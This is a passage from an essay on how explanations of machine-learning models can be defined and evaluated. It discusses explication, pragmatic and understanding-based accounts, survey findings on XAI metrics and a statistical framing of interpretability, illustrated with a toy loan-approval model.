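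A stronger reply is that a useful definition doesn't have to match everything people call an explanation. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word *explication* for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves a purpose. Temperature, for example, replaced "warm" in physics. In a cold room, a metal rail feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, but physicists don't regard this as a counterexample to their definition. Carnap required the new concept to be exact, fruitful and as simple as possible, and to resemble the old one, though not in every case.

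A bank could adopt an explication for its refusal letters in which an explanation of a refusal is a smallest set of changes the applicant could make that would lead the model to approve. A tenant with steady income, high debt and no guarantor would have two explanations, "find a guarantor" and "reduce your debt". This explication excludes prototypes and circuits, but nobody needs those in a refusal letter.

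Moshkovitz and colleagues regard counterfactual explanations as a good example of a well-specified objective, because researchers defined the goal as finding minimal changes that alter a prediction and can adapt that goal to different tasks. They find no agreed definition of feature-based explanation, or of the "concepts" that many newer methods extract from networks. They say a definition need not be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what is being explained and to whom.

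Páez's charge of arbitrariness doesn't apply to the bank's definition, because anyone can check whether the model approves an applicant who makes the changes. His charge that stipulation is unworkable is stronger, because an engineer looking for a fault in the model and a researcher studying its circuits each need a different definition. Guidotti and colleagues asked for a general formalism, which a collection of explications for separate purposes does not provide.

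### Dependence on who is asking

According to pragmatic theories, what counts as an explanation depends on the people involved. Peter Achinstein defines explaining a thing as saying something with the intention of making that thing understandable. Bas van Fraassen treats explanations as answers to why-questions, each of which has three parts: the fact in question, the alternatives to it, and a relation that determines what counts as relevant.

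Suppose the refused tenant asks, "Why did the model refuse me and not my neighbour?" If the neighbour differs only in having low debt, the answer is the tenant's high debt. If the neighbour differs only in having a guarantor, the answer is the lack of a guarantor. The correct answer for the same refusal therefore depends on whom the tenant is compared with.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, conclude that finding a good explanation is currently an ill-defined problem because it depends on the goal, the recipient and the circumstances. They list five purposes, from getting people to accept a system to correcting its errors. They also distinguish "why did the system deny me credit", which is about the model, from "why am I not credit-worthy", which is about the applicant's finances.

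But a concept can depend on context and still be defined exactly. Whether Paris lies to the north depends on where one is standing, yet "north of" is a precise relation between two places. A definition of explanation can likewise include the audience and the purpose as terms, much as van Fraassen's account includes the alternatives. *In Terms of Explainability* compares four earlier definitions of this kind. All of them mention the recipients, but they differ on whether to include the context, the goal or the aspect that needs explaining.

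Adding terms does not guarantee a good definition, though. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen set no limits on the relevance relation, so any truth could help explain any other if the relation were chosen to suit. A bank could declare surnames relevant and explain a refusal by the applicant's surname. Páez makes a related complaint, that people who use pragmatic theories tend to describe how the word "explanation" is used and pay little attention to how it should be used. A definition that refers to an audience and a purpose therefore also needs a condition that holds for every audience and purpose, such as that the answer be true of the model.

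The definition in *In Terms of Explainability* also relies on the word "understand". The paper says that people understand something if and only if they have one or more "understanding-related abilities", which is circular until someone lists the abilities. It names two: comprehending how the information is presented and interpreting its content. An applicant refused by a bank could do both with the bank's letter and still not know what to do next.

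### Useful explanations that are not strictly true

Surrogate models are useful even though most of them are wrong about some inputs. Páez accepts them as "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and compares them with the simplified models that scientists use. Surrogates make explanation hard to define, because requiring truth would exclude most of them and not requiring it may admit plain falsehoods.

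A definition can require explanations to be true and still admit surrogates, as long as the explanation includes the surrogate's error rate and a description of the applicants to whom that rate applies. For example, the false claim "The model approves only people with a guarantor" can be replaced with the true claim "This rule gives the model's decision for 14 of the 16 possible applicants."

An overall error rate can still hide the errors that matter most to a particular reader. The rule correctly predicts that the model refuses the tenant with steady income and high debt, but it wrongly implies that reducing the debt would make no difference. An evaluation should therefore measure error on the questions the reader will ask, including what would change the decision.

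In contrast to Páez, *In Terms of Explainability* ends by adding two requirements to its definition: the information must be provably correct, and it must measurably contribute to understanding. It justifies them on the grounds that explanations based on false information are undesirable. But it also says that explanations need not meet these requirements, so the new definition is better read as a definition of a good explanation. A surrogate with a proven error rate could meet the first requirement if the bank states the error.

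### Understanding in place of explanation

Páez instead defines success by what people can do. He borrows Henk de Regt's example of a student who correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming. The student knows the cause but doesn't yet understand why the warming happens, which would take some grasp of how the greenhouse effect connects the two. Following Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, Páez holds that people who understand something can say what would have happened if things had been different and how to bring about a desired change. Other signs of understanding are the ability to repair, improve, profit from or game a system.

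This account has a clear advantage over asking people whether they feel that they understand, because researchers can test it. It is also less permissive than it first appears. Páez says he wants many methods to flourish, but he doubts that several popular ones provide understanding:

- Counterfactual explainers can give drastically different answers after tiny changes to the input, and they need a measure of how close two inputs are, which nobody knows how to choose in a principled way.
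- A counterfactual tells people how to change an output but not why the output changes. Many explainers also ignore connections between features, such as the effect of a higher income on debt.
- In one experiment, heat maps gave people very limited help in anticipating a network's output for new images.

Páez prefers simple surrogates, such as short decision trees and lists of rules, because people can use them to work out what would happen in other cases. The evidence for this is mixed. In the experiment on diabetes advice, which he cites, rules helped people identify the factor that decided the system's advice but did not help them predict what it would advise in new situations. Prediction is closer to what he means by understanding, so by his own standard the rules did not do much better than the methods he criticises.

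Even if understanding is defined by success, someone still has to define success by deciding which questions a person should be able to answer, and how many. An applicant who knows only that a guarantor always leads to approval can get a loan every time by finding one, but cannot say what the model does with people who have no guarantor. Páez accepts that there is no single benchmark and that standards change. In the seventeenth century, for example, most scientists found only contact forces intelligible, but in the eighteenth, after Newton, they accepted action at a distance. Páez's account moves the problem from "explanation" to "understanding", where the same choices arise as in any test of comprehensibility. The advantage is that once someone has made those choices, an experiment can test whether a person understands the model.

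#### Persuasive falsehoods

Páez's account can reject a persuasive but false explanation if the test of understanding is whether the explanation works in use. Suppose a bank tells tenants whose applications it refused that its model favours homeowners. This sounds plausible, but a tenant who buys a home and changes nothing else will be refused again. The explanation fails in use, so Páez can say that it gave the tenant no understanding.

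But if the bank's homeowners are exactly the applicants with guarantors, the false explanation predicts the model's decisions as well as "approve only with a guarantor" does. Only a question about an unusual case, such as a homeowner without a guarantor, can distinguish the two explanations. A good test must therefore include hypothetical cases and take the correct answers from the model, which makes truth a requirement again, at least for the answers.

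Páez rejects a strict requirement of truth, partly because many statements about what would have happened are impossible to verify. Anyone who can run a model can test such statements about it by changing an application and seeing what the model does. The objection does apply to statements about the world outside the model, such as how the climate or the economy would have changed, or whether a higher income would also lead the applicant to pay off debts.

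A true explanation can also mislead. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman that the model would approve her loan if she had a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. The bank doesn't mention that the model would also approve her if she were a man. She could follow the advice and get the loan, so checking whether the explanation worked in practice would not reveal the discrimination. Asking her what else would have changed the decision could reveal it.

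Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, their picture of how things work. This makes it harder to exclude persuasive falsehoods, because a false explanation may fit a mistaken picture better than a true one does. They acknowledge this danger, warning that a doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation matches what the doctor already believes, even though the AI model does not.

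### What researchers measure in practice

Long surveys of the field have arrived at different lists, which would be surprising if the four criteria were well understood. Sokol and Flach proposed 36 items for describing an explainer, in five groups, though many of the items are facts about the method, such as which models it works with. Nauta and colleagues identified 12 properties of a good explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that introduced ways of measuring explanations without human participants. They sorted more than 400 metrics into 41 groups and related the groups to seven criteria.

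| | Sokol and Flach | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Soundness | Correctness | Part of fidelity |
| Completeness | Completeness: how well the explanation generalises | Completeness: how much of the model it describes | Part of fidelity |
| Compactness | Parsimony | Compactness | Parsimony |
| Comprehensibility | Several items, including complexity and coherence | Several properties, including composition and context | Not measured directly; parsimony and plausibility serve as substitutes |

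All three lists cover soundness and compactness, but they differ much more on the other two criteria. The same number can also be evidence for different criteria, depending on the list. For example, the surrogate "approve only with a guarantor" agrees with the loan model on 87.5% of inputs. Sokol and Flach would count this as a measure of soundness, while Nauta and colleagues treat agreement with the model's outputs as a kind of completeness.

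Researchers also use the word "consistency" in different senses. Nauta and colleagues use it partly to mean that two models with identical outputs should get identical explanations, if the explainer looks only at inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues require only that an explainer give the same result when run again on the same case, since two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. Subhash and colleagues point out that the same property can also have different names: some papers call it robustness, and others call it stability or even fidelity. By comparing formulas instead of names, they reduced Nauta and colleagues' 12 properties to four: robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people).

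Dembinsky and colleagues merged correctness and completeness because they consider the two too closely connected to measure separately. They argue that an explanation misrepresents the model if it omits an important feature. Merging them is reasonable for feature-attribution metrics, but it doesn't show that the concepts are the same. The rule "Guarantor, so approve" is true without exception but applies to only half of the loan model's inputs, and both facts are easy to measure.

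In their survey, 18 of the 41 groups of metrics directly measure fidelity, while only two measure coverage. Few metrics come with a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones. The most common approach, which appears in 119 publications, compares explanations with a known correct answer. That answer is sometimes a human's opinion of what the model should rely on. A faithful explanation then gets a low score if the model relies on the wrong thing, and a false but persuasive explanation can get a high one.

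Many researchers hardly measure how good their explanations are. Nauta and colleagues found that of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples, and one in five included a user study. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample from 2023 and 2024, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. The two samples come from different sets of conferences, so the lower share of user studies doesn't prove a decline.

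Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners gives a similar picture of how people use explanations:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What were the explanations for? | Finding patterns in data, 58.8%; increasing trust, 58.8%; debugging, 52.9%; complying with regulations, 8.8% |
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented, 52.9%; popular, 47.1%; backed by rigorous research, 29.4% |
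| How did you evaluate the explanations? | Against expert knowledge, 44.1%; sanity checks, 38.2%; quantitative metrics, 35.3%; user studies, 11.8% |
| What was difficult? | Explaining the results to end users, 44.1%; fitting explanations into workflows, 38.2%; choosing the method's settings, 26.5%; choosing a method, 23.5% |
| Did the explanations help? | Significantly, 44.1%; moderately, 32.4% |

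Respondents could choose several answers to many questions, and each person accounts for about three percentage points. Another 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

The last row of the table may support Páez, because three quarters of these people found explanations helpful without an agreed definition. But people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The difficulty of choosing methods and settings suggests that the lack of definitions causes practical problems.

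Some researchers expect good definitions to emerge later, as theory followed practice in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt it, because deep learning had benchmarks that showed clearly whether a new method was better, and research on explanations has nothing comparable. The confusion in the literature shows that researchers haven't agreed on definitions, and the lack of such benchmarks partly explains why. But the confusion is weak evidence that they can't agree, since much of it is over names that different groups chose independently.

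### Explanation as a statistical problem

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents a more optimistic view. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. People who explain models can make similar mistakes. In one demonstration, a simple classifier could partly predict whether a film review was positive from the internal activity of an untrained language model with random weights.

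The paper proposes that researchers specify three things before they look for an explanation:

- the questions it should answer, and how much each one matters (*μ*);
- the class of explanations they will accept (*E*);
- a measure of the error in each answer (*D*).

The error of an explanation *e* is then its average error over the questions:

*L*(*e*) = average, over questions *q* drawn from *μ*, of *D*(true answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

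The best explanation is the member of *E* with the smallest error. Different people can choose different questions, so there is no single correct explanation of a network. But the paper argues that once they have fixed all three, finding the best explanation is an "objective inference problem".

In the loan example, the questions are what the model decides for each of the 16 possible applicants, all equally important. Only rules that use at most one feature are allowed, and each is scored by its share of wrong answers. The best rule is "approve only with a guarantor", which is wrong for 2 of the 16. Every other allowed rule does worse, so the task is *identifiable*, meaning that it has only one best answer.

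If the task covers only the eight applicants without a guarantor, "approve with steady income", "approve with low debt" and "refuse everyone" are each wrong about two of them, and no rule in the class does better. The task no longer has a unique answer, so reporting only one of these rules would be arbitrary. The paper argues that most common interpretability tasks have this problem, and it recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well.

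Asking other kinds of questions can help. Questions about decisions can't distinguish a program that follows "(*I* and *D*) or *G*" from one that follows "(*I* or *G*) and (*D* or *G*)", but a researcher can tell them apart by forcing the program's first intermediate result to "no" while it processes applicant A. A program that follows the first formula still approves A because of the guarantor, while one that follows the second refuses A.

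The proposal also includes a check against persuasive falsehoods, in which researchers apply the same method to versions of the network with random weights and see whether the results look equally good. Twenty random versions are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, because the smallest possible *p*-value is then 1/21, or about 4.8%. This test would expose a method that finds convincing patterns in any network, but passing it doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

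Three of the four criteria fit easily into the framework. The error measure expresses soundness, the choice of questions determines what a complete explanation must cover, and a limit on the class of explanations can enforce compactness. Comprehensibility doesn't fit as easily. One can restrict the class to explanations that people are likely to follow, but the paper says the framework is not meant for studies of what people understand. The paper also excludes exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them.

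*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares Páez's pragmatic approach and cites his earlier work in support of it. Once someone has chosen a purpose, Páez's next step is to see whether people succeed in using the explanations they receive. The paper goes further, arguing that some explanations serve the chosen purpose better than others, whether or not anyone finds them convincing.

The paper doesn't provide the definition that Páez doubts is possible, because researchers must choose the class of acceptable explanations in advance. It acknowledges that they could choose questions and a class that favour the explanation they already prefer, and it says they should report their choices so that others can object. A researcher who accepts only one-feature rules has already decided that a prototype doesn't count as an explanation, and calculating the errors of those rules can't show whether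 that decision was right.
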